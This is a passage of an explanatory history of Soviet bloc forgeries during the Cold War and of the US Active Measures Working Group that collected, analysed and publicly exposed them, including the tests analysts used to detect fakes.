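# What Cold War counter-forgery units teach about responding to AI-scale disinformation

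## What was a Soviet forgery, and how did it spread?

A Soviet forgery was a fake document that the KGB (the Soviet Union's security and foreign intelligence service) or an allied service made and planted abroad. Most often it was a letter, cable or memorandum in the name of an American official. The Soviet bloc used forgeries during the Cold War to discredit the United States, divide it from its allies and turn opinion in Asia, Africa and Latin America against it. From 1981, a small unit in Washington called the Active Measures Working Group collected the forgeries and publicly exposed them. Its work has attracted new interest now that artificial intelligence can produce convincing documents, voices and pictures in minutes.

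In February 1957, *Neues Deutschland*, an official East German newspaper, published a typical forgery. It was a letter in which Nelson Rockefeller, of the oil family, seemed to lay out for President Eisenhower a plan to dominate the world, using economic aid to disguise military pacts. In *Psywar by Forgery*, a secret CIA study of the period, Fryxell found the letter's tone credible and its execution clumsy, but it still spread far.

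### Active measures, disinformation and propaganda

The KGB classed forgery as one of its "active measures", a literal translation of the Russian *aktivnyye meropriyatiya*. *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications* (Schoen and Lamb, 2012), a history of the working group, treats the term as a catch-all for front groups, covert broadcasting, planted stories, forgeries and the buying of influential people, and at its widest for incitement, assassination and terrorism. *Disinformation* (Godson, 2017), Godson's testimony to a US Senate committee, also includes open techniques such as official propaganda and cultural diplomacy.

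American officials never fully agreed on what counted as an active measure. Abrams writes in *Beyond Propaganda* that the State Department and the CIA wanted a narrow definition, while others would have included overt propaganda and strategic deception. Abrams favours a scheme by Dennis Kux, the working group's first chairman, who sorted Soviet foreign policy activities by how well Moscow hid its involvement. "White" activities were open and included diplomacy, trade and official news. "Grey" activities were carried out through front organisations and foreign communist parties that were widely known to be under Soviet control. Kux placed forgeries among the "black" activities, which were secret.

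Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads deliberately, usually with its source hidden. The hidden source is the main difference between disinformation and open propaganda. Listeners who heard Radio Moscow denounce American policy knew who was talking and could discount it, but readers could not do the same when a Bombay weekly under Soviet control printed the same charge as its own discovery. *What's Old Is New Again*, a study of Cold War lessons for the present, adds that effective disinformation must be impossible to trace to a government, so intelligence services usually do the work. The working group made the same distinction between disinformation and propaganda in the subtitle of the 1987 report it wrote for the U.S. State Department, *Soviet Influence Activities: A Report on Active Measures and Propaganda*. In practice the two reinforced each other, since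 Radio Moscow could quote the Bombay weekly.

A forgery is a fabricated document, recording, image or video that its maker presents as the authentic work of a named person or body. Disinformation is a broader category, and the Soviet Union spread plenty of it without forgeries. In March 1957, for example, rumours spread in Paris that the French and Israeli general staffs were planning a new attack on Egypt. Fryxell reports that every traceable rumour of this kind led back to the pro-Soviet director of a small weekly.

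Soviet bloc officers differed on how much truth a fake required. *What's Old Is New Again* quotes two defectors. Ladislav Bittman, who worked on disinformation for Czechoslovak intelligence, said he never built a big lie out of nothing. He looked for existing quarrels in a Western society and aggravated them, aiming at people without firm views. Laszlo Szabo, a Hungarian officer posted to London in 1965, recalled being told that "Truth is not important if the idea is good."

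Western services forged documents as well. The same study describes CIA forgeries against socialist candidates in Italy's 1948 election, and documents that British intelligence forged to blame a fictitious Arab group for British sabotage of ships carrying Jewish refugees. It argues that the Soviet effort still differed in scale and aim, and that the contest was uneven because the Soviet bloc had no free press where Western forgers could plant documents.

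### The makers

In May 1959 the Soviet leadership set up Department D within the KGB for active measures. In 1971 it upgraded the department to Service A, under a KGB general. The forging was already under way by 1957, when Fryxell's cases begin, and the allied services were skilled at it by then. In July 1957 East German intelligence mailed a French official a forged letter in which an American diplomat in Bonn appeared to recommend secret support for German ultranationalists. In June 1958 the Czechoslovak service forged an entire issue of an émigré newspaper in Munich and posted it to the paper's real subscribers. It had got one of the mailing lists by burgling the editorial office.

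A forgery could begin as an idea in Moscow or in a KGB residency, the service's station in a foreign capital. The U.S. State Department's *Soviet Active Measures* (1983), a study of recent forgeries, describes how it was then approved, prepared and planted. Approval came from the KGB's leadership, the Communist Party's International Department or the Secretariat of its Central Committee, depending on how sensitive the plan was. KGB specialists then prepared the document, and the head of the residency's active measures group controlled how it was planted. Two party departments worked alongside Service A. The International Information Department directed official media such as the news agency TASS, and the International Department handled front organisations, foreign communist parties and clandestine radio stations. A long campaign could use Service A and both departments, with a forgery supplying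 the "evidence" for the broadcasts.

Published figures for the staff range from 50 to 15,000 because they cover different groups of people. *What's Old Is New Again* reports that Service A grew from about 50 officers to 80 between 1975 and 1985 at the headquarters of the First Chief Directorate, the KGB's foreign intelligence arm. Schoen and Lamb give a figure of about 700 officers, citing congressional hearings in 1982 and 1985, but don't specify who is included. That figure may include officers in the residencies who handled active measures, and it may also be too high, since American officials were estimating from outside.

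*What's Old Is New Again* uses the figure of 15,000 for the whole First Chief Directorate, because in April 1982 the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, made active measures a duty of every foreign intelligence officer. Godson uses the same figure for the personnel of the entire active measures system. Either way, most of these people had other work, and the KGB expected its political officers abroad to spend about a quarter of their time on active measures. The closest figure for the number of people who wrote forgeries in Moscow is probably 50 to 80, though Service A also did other work and the figure leaves out the East Germans, Czechs and Hungarians.

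*What's Old Is New Again* cites a 1980 American estimate of $3 billion for Soviet "active measures". Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside the disinformation forever war* gives $3–4 billion a year but describes it as the budget for foreign propaganda, a much larger category. The same article reproduces a Soviet tally for 1981, which gives some idea of what such sums bought: 4,865 newspaper and magazine articles, 1,500 radio and television programmes, 3,000 conferences and exhibitions, 70 books and brochures, and 66 films. Forgeries can only have been a small part of that output. None of these estimates gives a separate figure for forgeries, so we can't use them to work out what a forged letter cost, which was presumably very little.

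### The Carter memorandum

In September 1980, while President Jimmy Carter was running for re-election, a forged National Security Council document surfaced. According to Schoen and Lamb, the KGB had written it and passed it through an agent to an American communist newspaper, which ran it under the headline "Carter's Secret Plan to Keep Black Africans and Black Americans at Odds". TASS then published its own article citing the newspaper, so the Soviet forgery looked like a report from the American press. Soviet embassies passed the TASS article to their contacts in other countries. The whole sequence took less than a month.

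The White House had no unit to handle the matter. The government's few specialists in Soviet disinformation were too junior to reach senior officials and could not coordinate a reply, so the president's spokesman held a press conference on 17 September and declared the paper a fake. The *Washington Post* carried the denial on page two. The spokesman, out of caution, would not say who had made the forgery, so the *Post*'s reporter had to guess. One guess was that Carter's political opponents, particularly Ronald Reagan, might be behind it.

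This case involved three separate tasks. Authentication means establishing whether an item is what it claims to be, which was easy for the White House because it was the supposed author. Attribution means establishing who made or spread the fake. This is usually harder, and the spokesman declined to attempt it in public. Exposure means showing the public that an item is fake and, where possible, who is behind it. The White House showed that the item was fake but not who was behind it, and that omission cast suspicion on an innocent party seven weeks before an election.

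Schoen and Lamb's account of the episode, including its attribution to the KGB, relies on Herbert Romerstein, a congressional investigator who later became the working group's leading expert, and on an interview with Kux. Both men opposed Soviet disinformation professionally, and no Soviet file confirms their account. Still, placing a story in a friendly foreign newspaper and then repeating it through TASS was standard KGB practice. The record of the House Intelligence Committee's July hearings, *Soviet active measures* (1982), includes the "secret plan" article.

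### How many there were

Richard Helms, a senior CIA officer, gave the first public count on 2 June 1961, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee about 32 forgeries that the agency had identified in the previous four years. The hearing also dealt with front organisations and forged news reports (Senate Judiciary Committee, 1961). The State Department's 1983 study puts the number of forgeries at 31.

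Fryxell also counts 32, but over a shorter period, 1957 to mid-1959, and by a looser rule. Only 18 of those cases were documents reproduced in facsimile. In the others, a newspaper or broadcaster quoted the text of a supposed document or merely alleged that one existed. The match with Helms's figure may therefore be a coincidence.

Congress then did not return to the subject for almost two decades. On 6 and 19 February 1980 a House subcommittee held hearings, which the House Intelligence Committee published as *Soviet covert action (the forgery offensive)* (1981). On 19 February the committee released a CIA study of Soviet forgeries, which U.S. News & World Report's *Department of Dirty Tricks, Soviet Style* (1980) described as the most complete disclosure yet.

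The State Department's 1983 study reproduces eight forgeries that surfaced in 1982. Helms's 32 forgeries in four years also average eight a year, but the two figures are hard to compare because the number discovered depends on how hard people look. According to Schoen and Lamb, the CIA stopped reporting on active measures after 1965, and its stations abroad did not all have orders to report on them monthly until late 1981.

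All these numbers are minimums. The State Department distinguished forgeries meant for the press from those meant for private circulation, which the KGB showed to a minister or diplomat in confidence. The supposed author of a private forgery might never hear of it, and so could not deny it. During the Falklands war of 1982, for instance, a fake Pentagon press release insulting Argentina circulated among Latin American diplomats in Washington and was probably never meant for print.

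### Where a forgery could be stopped

A forgery meant for the press had to pass through four stages: making, planting, pick-up and repetition. Opponents could try to stop it at any stage, but they had a much better chance at some stages than at others.

Abrams lists six steps in a Soviet disinformation campaign, and four of them, from the strategic go-ahead to the final translation, were finished before any outsider could see a document. The forgers needed genuine material to copy. Helms told the senators about one way they got it, in which Soviet bloc officials sent Christmas cards to Western diplomats, who felt obliged to send signed replies. The finished forgery was normally a photocopy, which let the forger paste a real letterhead and signature around a false text. Sometimes the forger had to change very little. In 1982 someone took a genuine sales letter from the aircraft maker Northrop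 and changed the addressee to the commander of the South African Air Force, creating false evidence of a broken arms embargo.

**Planting** put the document in front of its first audience. The most common method was an envelope with no return address, but a controlled newspaper was more reliable. Fryxell describes how this worked in Burma. The residency in Rangoon received the text from Moscow in Russian, translated it into English and gave it to one of half a dozen receptive papers, which made their own Burmese version. The residency then checked the printed version against the Russian and reported any variations to Moscow. The story that the United States had created the AIDS virus later started in a similar place, a small pro-Soviet paper in India. Independent editors could refuse to print a forgery. In January 1982 nobody in Athens would print a forged letter hinting at American support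 for a coup in Greece, and the Athens daily that took it up some weeks later did so to cast doubt on it. A warning could also work, as in 1960, when the State Department countered a forged embassy memorandum about U-2 spy planes before the Tokyo newspapers that had received it published anything.

**Pick-up** was the moment when a second outlet, preferably a bigger or more respectable one, took the story from the first. The Carter memorandum reached this stage when TASS reported it. Many forgeries were never picked up, and novelty seems to have mattered. In July 1958 the Soviet embassy in London released a letter from a supposed American pilot who threatened to drop an atomic bomb off the English coast, and newspapers across the West discussed it. The embassy released two more such letters six days later and a fourth in September, but the press virtually ignored them.

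Repetition was the hardest stage to stop because each new report could cite the last. In May 1958 *Neues Deutschland* published a forged Pentagon letter reporting that 67.3 per cent of American air crews were psychoneurotic. A month later the *Delhi Times* reprinted it, and TASS and the Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* ran it again, crediting the *Delhi Times*. KGB officers called this the "echo effect". The Rockefeller letter and a companion piece were replayed more than a hundred times by the end of November 1958, about 80 per cent of them in Moscow broadcasts. A set of doctored American war plans was denounced as soon as it appeared in a Norwegian magazine in 1967, but it had resurfaced more than 20 times by 1983. In December 1982 it prompted questions in the city council of Graz, Austria.

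## How did the American counter-forgery group work?

The Active Measures Working Group was a committee of officials from several agencies. At its busiest, it met once a week in a State Department conference room to review the latest Soviet fakes and decide which to expose. The members had other jobs, and the group had no budget. Schoen and Lamb reconstructed its history from government records and interviews with participants.

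### Why exposure stopped, and what revived it

By 1975 nobody in the US government was exposing Soviet disinformation in an organised way, partly because of détente. President Nixon took office in 1969 promising negotiation instead of confrontation, and during the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of treaties to limit arms and reduce tension. Officials who wanted those treaties did not want to quarrel publicly over a forged letter.

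Scandals at home made the subject harder for American agencies to address. In the 1960s President Johnson came to believe that foreign communists controlled the movement against the Vietnam War, and he ordered the CIA to monitor American citizens for evidence of it. The programme, CHAOS, compiled files on thousands of people. Helms, by then the agency's director, reported in November 1967 finding no contact between the activists and foreign embassies, but the programme continued and Nixon later expanded it. The FBI meanwhile ran COINTELPRO, in which agents harassed and discredited groups as different as the antiwar movement and the Ku Klux Klan. The press and Congress learned of these abuses in 1973 and 1974, and by early 1975 the White House faced eight congressional investigations and hearings on the CIA. In the early 1980s the FBI was still nervous about anything resembling COINTELPRO,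 and its representatives said little at the working group's first meetings.

William Colby, who ran the CIA from 1973 to 1975, used the scandals to reorganise it. He cut back covert action and counterintelligence in favour of technical collection and better analysis. He also forced out James Angleton, the head of counterintelligence, and most of Angleton's staff, who had been responsible for dealing with Soviet forgeries. Angleton's long hunt for a Soviet mole had ended careers and disrupted operations, so many of his colleagues were glad to drop the subject of deception. CIA officers abroad still collected reports on Soviet covert activity, but their directorate treated these as operational papers and rarely showed them to the agency's analysts.

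The revival began in Congress, where several intelligence committee staffers, including Romerstein, wanted the CIA to resume reporting on active measures. In April 1979 Representative John Ashbrook, an ally of Romerstein's, changed the subject during a hearing to ask the CIA's director whether Moscow had agents in the foreign press. The director thought so but had no hard evidence, and Ashbrook asked for a written report. The forgery hearings followed in February 1980. By then the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had ended détente, and that November Ronald Reagan won the presidency on a promise to confront Moscow.

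Reagan's appointees found a useful witness in Stanislav Levchenko, who had run active measures at the KGB's Tokyo residency until he asked the Americans for asylum in October 1979. In the summer of 1981 the CIA let him brief State Department officials, many of whom thought forgeries were best ignored. William Casey, the new CIA director, told his agency to collect more on the subject. In July 1981 the agency finished a top secret study of Soviet active measures. It then printed 3,000 copies of a less secret version, which may have been the most widely distributed CIA report up to that time.

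### A committee inside the State Department

Two mid-level State Department officials proposed the working group. Mark Palmer dealt with Europe, where a Soviet campaign was trying to stop the deployment of new American missiles. Robert Peck dealt with South Asia and had a personal grievance, because the Turkish press had once falsely named him as a CIA agent and he had left his post in Turkey early. They persuaded Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, and then went to Dennis Kux in the department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research. Kux's office handled relations with the CIA, which often refused to share information with the department. Kux formed the group in the spring or summer of 1981, though the exact date is uncertain.

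Accounts differ on how far the CIA was behind it. minulost.cz, a Czech website that republishes documents of the period, credits Casey with promoting the group. Schoen and Lamb find strong evidence that political appointees and the CIA's own specialists wanted the State Department to take the lead, but they can't establish whether or how the agency asked it to. The aim was to make rebuttals more credible. Kux recalled that the CIA's earlier rebuttals had carried little weight, which is unsurprising given how many forgeries accused the CIA of plots. He also wanted diplomats in charge because they would be careful about the political effects of an accusation.

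The group still fit awkwardly in the department. Kux summed up the department's normal attitude as "We don't want to dignify that kind of stuff with a comment." Its Soviet specialists doubted that disinformation had much effect, and its regional offices worried about embarrassing friendly governments whose citizens had fallen for a fake. Some colleagues in the department wanted to shut the group down, and its members called them the "Black Knights".

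The first members came from the State Department, the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Department and the US Information Agency (USIA), which presented American policy to foreign audiences. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy committee, soon joined. Early meetings had 10 to 15 people and later ones about 20. Some came only to watch. For example, the State Department's Soviet office sent a junior diplomat to keep an eye on Kux. The Pentagon's representatives pushed for bolder action, and sceptics could not easily dismiss them as political extremists because they were career officers and civil servants.

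The group had so little money that when it issued its first background paper in 1982, the analyst who had written it and a press officer stuffed the envelopes themselves.

### What it would expose, and what it left to others

The group had no precise mandate. Kux's instructions amounted to finding ways to counter Soviet active measures, and the members disagreed about how much that covered. The regional offices wanted to expose only the most blatant lies. Romerstein, who moved from Congress to USIA in 1983, wanted to attack Soviet policy by any means that served American interests, as long as the group told the truth.

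Kux limited the group to falsehoods it could expose with unclassified or declassified evidence. Audiences would have had to take secret evidence on trust, and they often did not trust Washington. The rule also suited the CIA and the FBI, which could withhold anything that might endanger an informant. It kept the workload manageable for a part-time committee, which could choose the cases it was likely to win. Kux also insisted on separating lies from propaganda. He had met Reagan appointees who confused ordinary Soviet foreign policy positions with disinformation, and he expected foreign editors to stop listening if the group did the same.

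The group sometimes went beyond this limit. American embassies in West Africa reported that Soviet trawlers were depleting local fish stocks and causing resentment, so the group published a paper on Soviet fishing. The paper publicised something true that embarrassed Moscow rather than correcting a lie. The group avoided some other subjects altogether, including Soviet support for terrorism, payments to American journalists and disinformation by allied governments.

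In December 1983 Walter Raymond, a CIA propaganda specialist who had moved to the NSC staff, set up a second, secret group for riskier work, the Soviet Political Action Working Group. It aimed to counter Soviet political initiatives around the world and to promote change inside the Soviet Union. The second aim meant running active measures against the Soviet Union, which Kux's group carefully avoided. Raymond's group saw more sensitive intelligence and had more ways to use it. Its members could respond to a Soviet operation covertly, ask a foreign intelligence service to deal with it, or pass filtered material to the State Department group for publication. Romerstein and several others attended both groups, which helped prevent their work from conflicting.

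This division of labour protected the open group, because officials who wanted a more aggressive campaign could now pursue it elsewhere. It also drew away some of the group's most energetic supporters, who by 1985 had turned their attention to secret operations in Central America.

### Report, analyze, publicize

The group called its routine Report-Analyze-Publicize. At first most forgeries reached it through the CIA. Kux also asked embassies for material, and the group instructed USIA's overseas offices to send in every forgery and piece of disinformation they found in the local media.

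*Possible Current Active Measures* (Young, 1982), a memorandum written by the group's executive secretary on 11 January 1982, gives an idea of an ordinary week. Young apologised for the "slim pickings" since the previous memorandum seven days earlier. The Mexico City newspaper *Excelsior* had printed stories linking Solidarity, the Polish trade union movement, to the CIA and alleging that it had planned an armed uprising. A Japanese newspaper had reported that American servicemen were working at an electronic surveillance base near Lop Nor in China, and Moscow radio had repeated the story and added commentary. The State Department had prepared a denial of the Chinese base for its spokesman but did not use it. It was also sending a telegram to alert its other posts to the Mexican stories. The routine's name does not mention alerting posts, but this may have been as useful as any publication,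 since it prepared embassies for a story that might not yet have reached them.

The State Department's intelligence analysts and the CIA's experts did the first analysis. The CIA kept a computerised database of forgeries, could question KGB defectors and had at least five specialists in active measures and front groups. Members then discussed the analysts' conclusions at the full meeting and argued over whether Moscow was responsible and whether they could show it in public. After a well-informed TASS official picked apart the group's facts at an early press conference, Kux wanted evidence strong enough to "get a grand jury indictment".

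The group had more trouble declassifying information than analyzing it. Each agency decided in advance what its representative could share, and at the FBI an assistant director had to approve it. When information from two agencies conflicted, comparing their sources could have helped, but the CIA and the FBI were less willing to reveal their sources than anything else. Kathleen Bailey, who chaired the group from 1986, usually cut the disputed passage.

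To publish evidence from secret sources, the group sometimes disguised the source or found public ones to replace it. In July 1984 African Olympic committees received letters, supposedly from the Ku Klux Klan, that threatened their athletes if they came to the Los Angeles games. An FBI informant inside the KGB had helped produce the letters and confirmed who had written them. Quoting him could have got him killed, so the group worked out how to disguise its source, and the FBI agreed to release part of what he had said. In another case, the CIA objected to publishing its material on Soviet officials expelled for spying, so a State Department press officer helped the analyst find public sources for the same facts.

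The group first went public on 9 October 1981 with *Soviet Active Measures: Forgery, Disinformation, Political Operations* (Special Report 88), a four-page report that described Soviet techniques and gave examples. The U.S. State Department addressed it to individuals, private groups and foreign governments, and distributed 14,000 copies. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* covered it. At a press conference two months later, officials handed out copies of forgeries and named an activist who had helped disinformation campaigns in Norway. Reporters showed less interest this time, but unlike Carter's spokesman a year earlier, the officials were willing to say who was responsible.

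### Papers, tours and reports to Congress

Two more special reports followed, in July 1982 and September 1983. In the 1983 report, the U.S. State Department identified the missile deployment in Europe as the main Soviet target, but also discussed accusations that the American ambassador in Nigeria had directed an assassination plot and that his colleague in Ghana had organised a coup attempt.

The group's most regular product was a series of background papers called Foreign Affairs Notes. David Hertzberg, a young analyst in Kux's bureau, wrote nearly all of them. Most were four to eight pages long and relied on published sources, often quoting Soviet officials and newspapers. American posts abroad distributed them in several languages. In 1985 the office in Germany gave out 13,577 copies of one paper, about a Soviet-sponsored youth festival in Moscow, to youth organisations, trade unions,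 state governments, universities and the press.

Schoen and Lamb list 23 of these notes between 1982 and 1988. Judging by their titles, only three are about forgeries, including the U.S. State Department's April 1983 study of recent fakes. Seven are tallies of Soviet officials expelled by foreign governments, and nine deal with front groups, peace committees and their gatherings. The rest cover Soviet radio, religion in the Soviet Union and the AIDS story. Forgeries were the best material for press conferences, but much of the group's writing was about the organisations that carried Soviet messages.

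Kux also took the evidence abroad. In the spring of 1983 he led the first of the briefing tours that one participant called "truth squads". Its stops included Morocco, Italy, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Kenya. Visiting six countries in eight days exhausted the team, and later teams visited about two a week. These later teams spent Monday at the American embassy. On Tuesday morning they briefed the host country's intelligence services, then showed local journalists forgeries and pointed out the mistakes in them. On Wednesday they flew to the next country and repeated the process.

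Some embassies expected an alarmist lecture about communism. Kux thought the tours succeeded because the team avoided ideology and because people dislike being duped, so they listened to someone who could explain how it had happened to them. The tours were also meant to keep later forgeries out of print, since an editor who had handled a few was more likely to check the next anonymous document before publishing it.

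By the autumn of 1985, the group had produced 20 unclassified documents and visited more than 20 countries. That autumn it gave its travelling presentation in the United States for the first time, to a Senate subcommittee.

Congress then required a larger, public report on active measures through a 1985 amendment to an unrelated bill. Newt Gingrich, the Republican congressman who added the amendment, believed that the American press and universities were not taking Soviet manipulation seriously. The U.S. State Department says it submitted the 83-page report on 30 July 1986, while Schoen and Lamb write that Bailey hand-delivered it to Gingrich in August. After the report was released to the public in early October, the department received hundreds of requests for copies and paid for a better-looking reprint. The second report came out in August 1987, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader,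 angrily held it up in front of George Shultz, Haig's successor as secretary of state.

### Leaders, gaps and decline

Kux left in January 1984 because the State Department rotates its diplomats. None of the senior officials in his bureau much wanted the group, and the job passed to Lucian Heichler, an office director one level below Kux. Heichler was well liked and kept the papers and tours going. After he retired in autumn 1985, a series of acting directors oversaw the group while the department and Reagan's allies in Congress fought over who should run the bureau.

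The department ended the dispute in the winter of 1985–86 by accepting a political appointee, Kathleen Bailey, a political scientist who had helped run USIA's research office. It preferred her to Lawrence Sulc, a former CIA officer with more combative ideas. The group had lacked direction for so long that Bailey thought she was starting it from scratch.

Some members resented a young woman from outside who was not an expert on active measures. When she arrived for her first meeting, Romerstein had already taken the head of the table. He told her he and his friends had decided what the report to Congress should contain. She sat at the other end and said nothing had been decided. He sometimes boycotted later meetings, so she telephoned him, interviewed him and wrote up his contribution herself. She pressed the other agencies to send people who knew the subject, collected their drafts on floppy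 disks and edited them into one text, which the whole group reviewed.

The first report's success led Reagan to order the State Department to set up a standing capability. For a while, Bailey had a small Office of Disinformation, Analysis and Response, with a director, Donald Sheehan, two staff members and a secretary. In May 1987 the group held a conference on disinformation for American journalists. The subject was still so sensitive that the published proceedings left out the journalists' names.

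Bailey left at the end of 1987 and Sheehan, who had less rank and influence, took over. The last Foreign Affairs Note came out in January 1988, and Hertzberg moved to another post soon afterwards. Relations with Moscow were improving, and many of the group's supporters at the NSC had lost their jobs in the Iran-Contra scandal, which grew out of secret arms sales to Iran. Shultz reportedly wanted no more such reports from his department. In the spring of 1988 a congressional committee asked USIA to write the next report. USIA's disinformation office consisted of Romerstein and one colleague, Todd Leventhal.

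The State Department issued one more annual report in 1989, but its contents were already a year old. Meetings dropped to once a month and then became rarer, and the CIA and FBI sent less experienced people. The FBI's later representatives included Robert Hanssen, who was spying for Moscow; two of Schoen and Lamb's interviewees recalled that he briefly led the group. Romerstein retired in 1989, and a member described the meetings of the 1990s as "an exercise in nostalgia". Leventhal wrote the final report for USIA in June 1992, six months after the Soviet Union dissolved.

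### Why it worked, according to Schoen and Lamb

Most committees of this kind achieve little, because each agency sends someone to guard its own interests. Schoen and Lamb tried to explain why this group succeeded by testing it against ten factors from management research, including purpose, authority, structure, rewards and leadership. Some of these factors don't explain its success, because the group had no formal authority over anyone, its members did not work in the same building, and service on it did little for most careers.

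Schoen and Lamb conclude that the group needed support from senior officials, but that support alone was not enough. Another group, which Palmer started in 1981 to study the Soviet Union's nationalities, lacked such support, and its papers went unread. Many of Reagan's other initiatives had powerful sponsors and still stalled. Schoen and Lamb give most weight to two forceful chairs, Kux and Bailey, and to a core of specialists who cared about the subject. The narrow mission also helped. The same people followed a case from the first report to publication, so they could see what worked and correct their mistakes, and each success made them more committed.

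Schoen and Lamb argue that the State Department's hostility to the group helped it. Committees often fail because the other agencies suspect the chair of serving the chair's own department. Kux and Bailey were plainly working against the State Department's instincts, so the other members trusted them. Schoen and Lamb doubt that anyone could easily copy this arrangement. Without protectors high in the department, the same hostility would probably have ended the group.

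The evidence has limits. Schoen and Lamb acknowledge that nobody can generalise with confidence from a single case, and they picked this one because it had gone well. They rely partly on what participants remembered more than twenty years later about work most of them were proud of. The government had declassified the minutes of only two meetings. Schoen and Lamb also approached Palmer and Morton Abramowitz, who headed the bureau in Bailey's time and was said to have disliked the group, but neither man could recall much.

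Their list of publications also complicates their emphasis on strong chairs. The number of Foreign Affairs Notes fell from four in 1983 to two in 1984, after Kux left, which fits their account. But it rose to five in 1985, when the group had Heichler and then no settled chairman, and dropped to two in 1986 under Bailey. Bailey's years look like the peak in their chart of weighted output because they count each major report as ten shorter papers. That weighting is fair for documents of more than 80 pages, and she deserves credit for getting them written. The shorter papers seem to have depended more on Hertzberg than on the chair, and they stopped when he left.

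## How did analysts prove that a document was a Soviet forgery?

The working group asked whether each suspicious document was fake and whether Moscow had made it. The first question was usually easier to answer. The official or company named as the author could deny writing it, and analysts could compare it with genuine papers. Neither method identified the forger, who might be a KGB officer, another government's agent or a crank. Schoen and Lamb quote Kux as saying that nobody could be certain a forgery was Soviet "unless you can get the fellow who prepared it".

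The group could almost never prove that a document was a Soviet forgery. Instead it looked for patterns, with help from defectors who had worked on Soviet bloc disinformation and knew the forgers' methods. It also needed evidence that would persuade outsiders, because denials often didn't. In June 1982 several African newspapers printed a forged letter on the letterhead of Aviation Personnel International, a New Orleans recruitment company. The letter implied that the US government was encouraging the company to find combat-trained helicopter pilots for South Africa. The company exposed the forgery in a sworn affidavit to a federal court. The affidavit was enough for anyone who trusted the company, but readers who already believed in a secret American alliance with South Africa would have expected the company to lie.

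### The tests

According to Kux, the group looked first at the quality of the work. He considered Soviet forgers professionals, unlike the Libyans and assorted cranks, so a clumsy document was probably not from Moscow. The test was not always reliable. In 1983 Ed Koch, the mayor of New York, received a transcript of a supposed meeting between the American defence secretary and the Saudi government. Kux thought the forgery "very, very well done", but learned that it was Israeli when he telephoned an aide of Koch's, who said the Israeli consul general had supplied it.

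Crude work could mislead as well. In the autumn of 1982 a forged Pentagon paper circulated in Arab countries as evidence that the United States had helped plan Israel's invasion of Lebanon. It had an oversized Defense Department seal, the postcode of the Government Printing Office and many spelling mistakes. By Kux's test these flaws should have pointed away from Moscow, yet the U.S. State Department included the paper in its April 1983 study of Soviet forgeries and noted that it matched Soviet propaganda. The department explained that Soviet quality varied with the time available and the intended audience, which, if true, means that poor quality could not rule out a Soviet origin.

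The group then looked for formatting mistakes. Forgers copied genuine documents, which were often out of date by the time they used them, so a fake cable might have an old numbering system or the wrong "tags", the State Department's classification codes. These mistakes could be small. A manual that USIA (then called the International Communication Agency) wrote for its overseas posts in February 1982 reproduces a convincing forgery with four errors: an improper expiry date, the wrong country code for the Netherlands, a missing classification symbol beside one paragraph, and outdated instructions for lowering the document's secrecy level. The manual survives in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982), a folder of White House papers.

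The State Department's study lists other mistakes. A forged military memorandum used a three-digit army post office number, but all the real ones had five digits. A fake Pentagon press release had the same number as a genuine one about contract awards. Newspapers printed a photograph of the envelope in which Northrop had supposedly mailed its offer to South Africa, but its 20-cent stamp was not the correct international postage. Some mistakes were obvious only to people who knew the supposed author. A forged letter from Alexander Haig to Joseph Luns, NATO's secretary general, began "Dear Joseph", but Haig always wrote "Dear Joe". Another forger misspelled the commerce secretary's name in a memorandum that the secretary had supposedly signed.

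A single slip proved little, since real clerks also make mistakes, but several together were hard to explain as honest errors. Even then, they gave almost no evidence of who the forger was, because anyone with an old cable to copy could have got the numbering wrong. Analysts also had little physical evidence, because they had a photocopy rather than the original. Under confidential guidance that accompanied the manual, embassies were therefore to try to get the original document with its covering letter and wrapping, write nothing on them, and send everything to Washington.

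Language was better evidence of origin. One forged memorandum used the British spelling "manoeuvre", which the State Department connected with the British English taught in Soviet schools. Schools in many other countries also taught British English, so the spelling showed only that the author was probably not American. The Aviation Personnel International letter contained a more revealing phrase, "competent bodies", a literal translation of *kompetentnyye organy*, which is a Russian euphemism for the security services. An American recruiter would have had no reason to use it. Soviet forgers also sometimes spelled foreign place names as a Russian speaker would.

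Finally, the group considered the message, the target and the timing. Kux found that Soviet forgeries usually fitted whatever campaign Moscow was running. For example, a fake Commerce Department memorandum about a disputed gas pipeline from the Soviet Union reached journalists and European officials in late May 1982, just before Western leaders met at Versailles to discuss the economy. According to the manual, Soviet forgeries also usually arrived by post with no request for payment, which made it less likely that an ordinary swindler had sent them.

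This was probably the weakest of the tests, although Kux thought the answer was usually obvious. Many people with no connection to the KGB also opposed American policy, read the same newspapers and knew when the summits were. Analysts whose job was to find Soviet forgeries were also likely to see a Soviet purpose in a document that could have had several purposes.

### Strong enough for a grand jury

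Kux adopted the rule that a case had to be strong enough to "get a grand jury indictment" after a TASS official picked apart the group's facts at a press conference. He remembered it as his "bleakest day in the Foreign Service". From then on, the group had to show both that an item was disinformation and that the Soviets were behind it before making a public accusation.

In American law, a grand jury decides whether a prosecutor has enough evidence to put someone on trial. The prosecutor needs to show only probable cause, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed to convict. Schoen and Lamb suggest that Kux's phrase was a misnomer because the group followed the higher standard.

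The published evidence seems strong enough to show that a document was fake, but it often gives little more than reasonable grounds for suspecting who made it. The State Department's study describes each forgery's errors, its likely purpose and how it surfaced, but for most of them it offers no direct evidence of a Soviet author. Readers had to infer one from the pattern. The inference was reasonable, given what defectors had said about Soviet methods, but it was open to serious challenge.

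The group also had to decide how much of its evidence to reveal. The confidential guidance told press officers to ask a journalist for time if a document didn't "feel" right. They were to say what was wrong with it if they could, but without giving too many specifics, because each detail would help the Soviets make better forgeries. They could reveal some of the signs on a "background" basis, meaning the journalist would not attribute them to the officer.

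Fourteen months later, the State Department was less cautious and published a study describing "Dear Joseph", the postage stamp and the "competent bodies". Kux's rule made some disclosure unavoidable, because an editor could not check a mistake that nobody would describe. The forgers could then correct those mistakes, though they would still have had trouble keeping up with every change in American paperwork.

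### The cables from Rome

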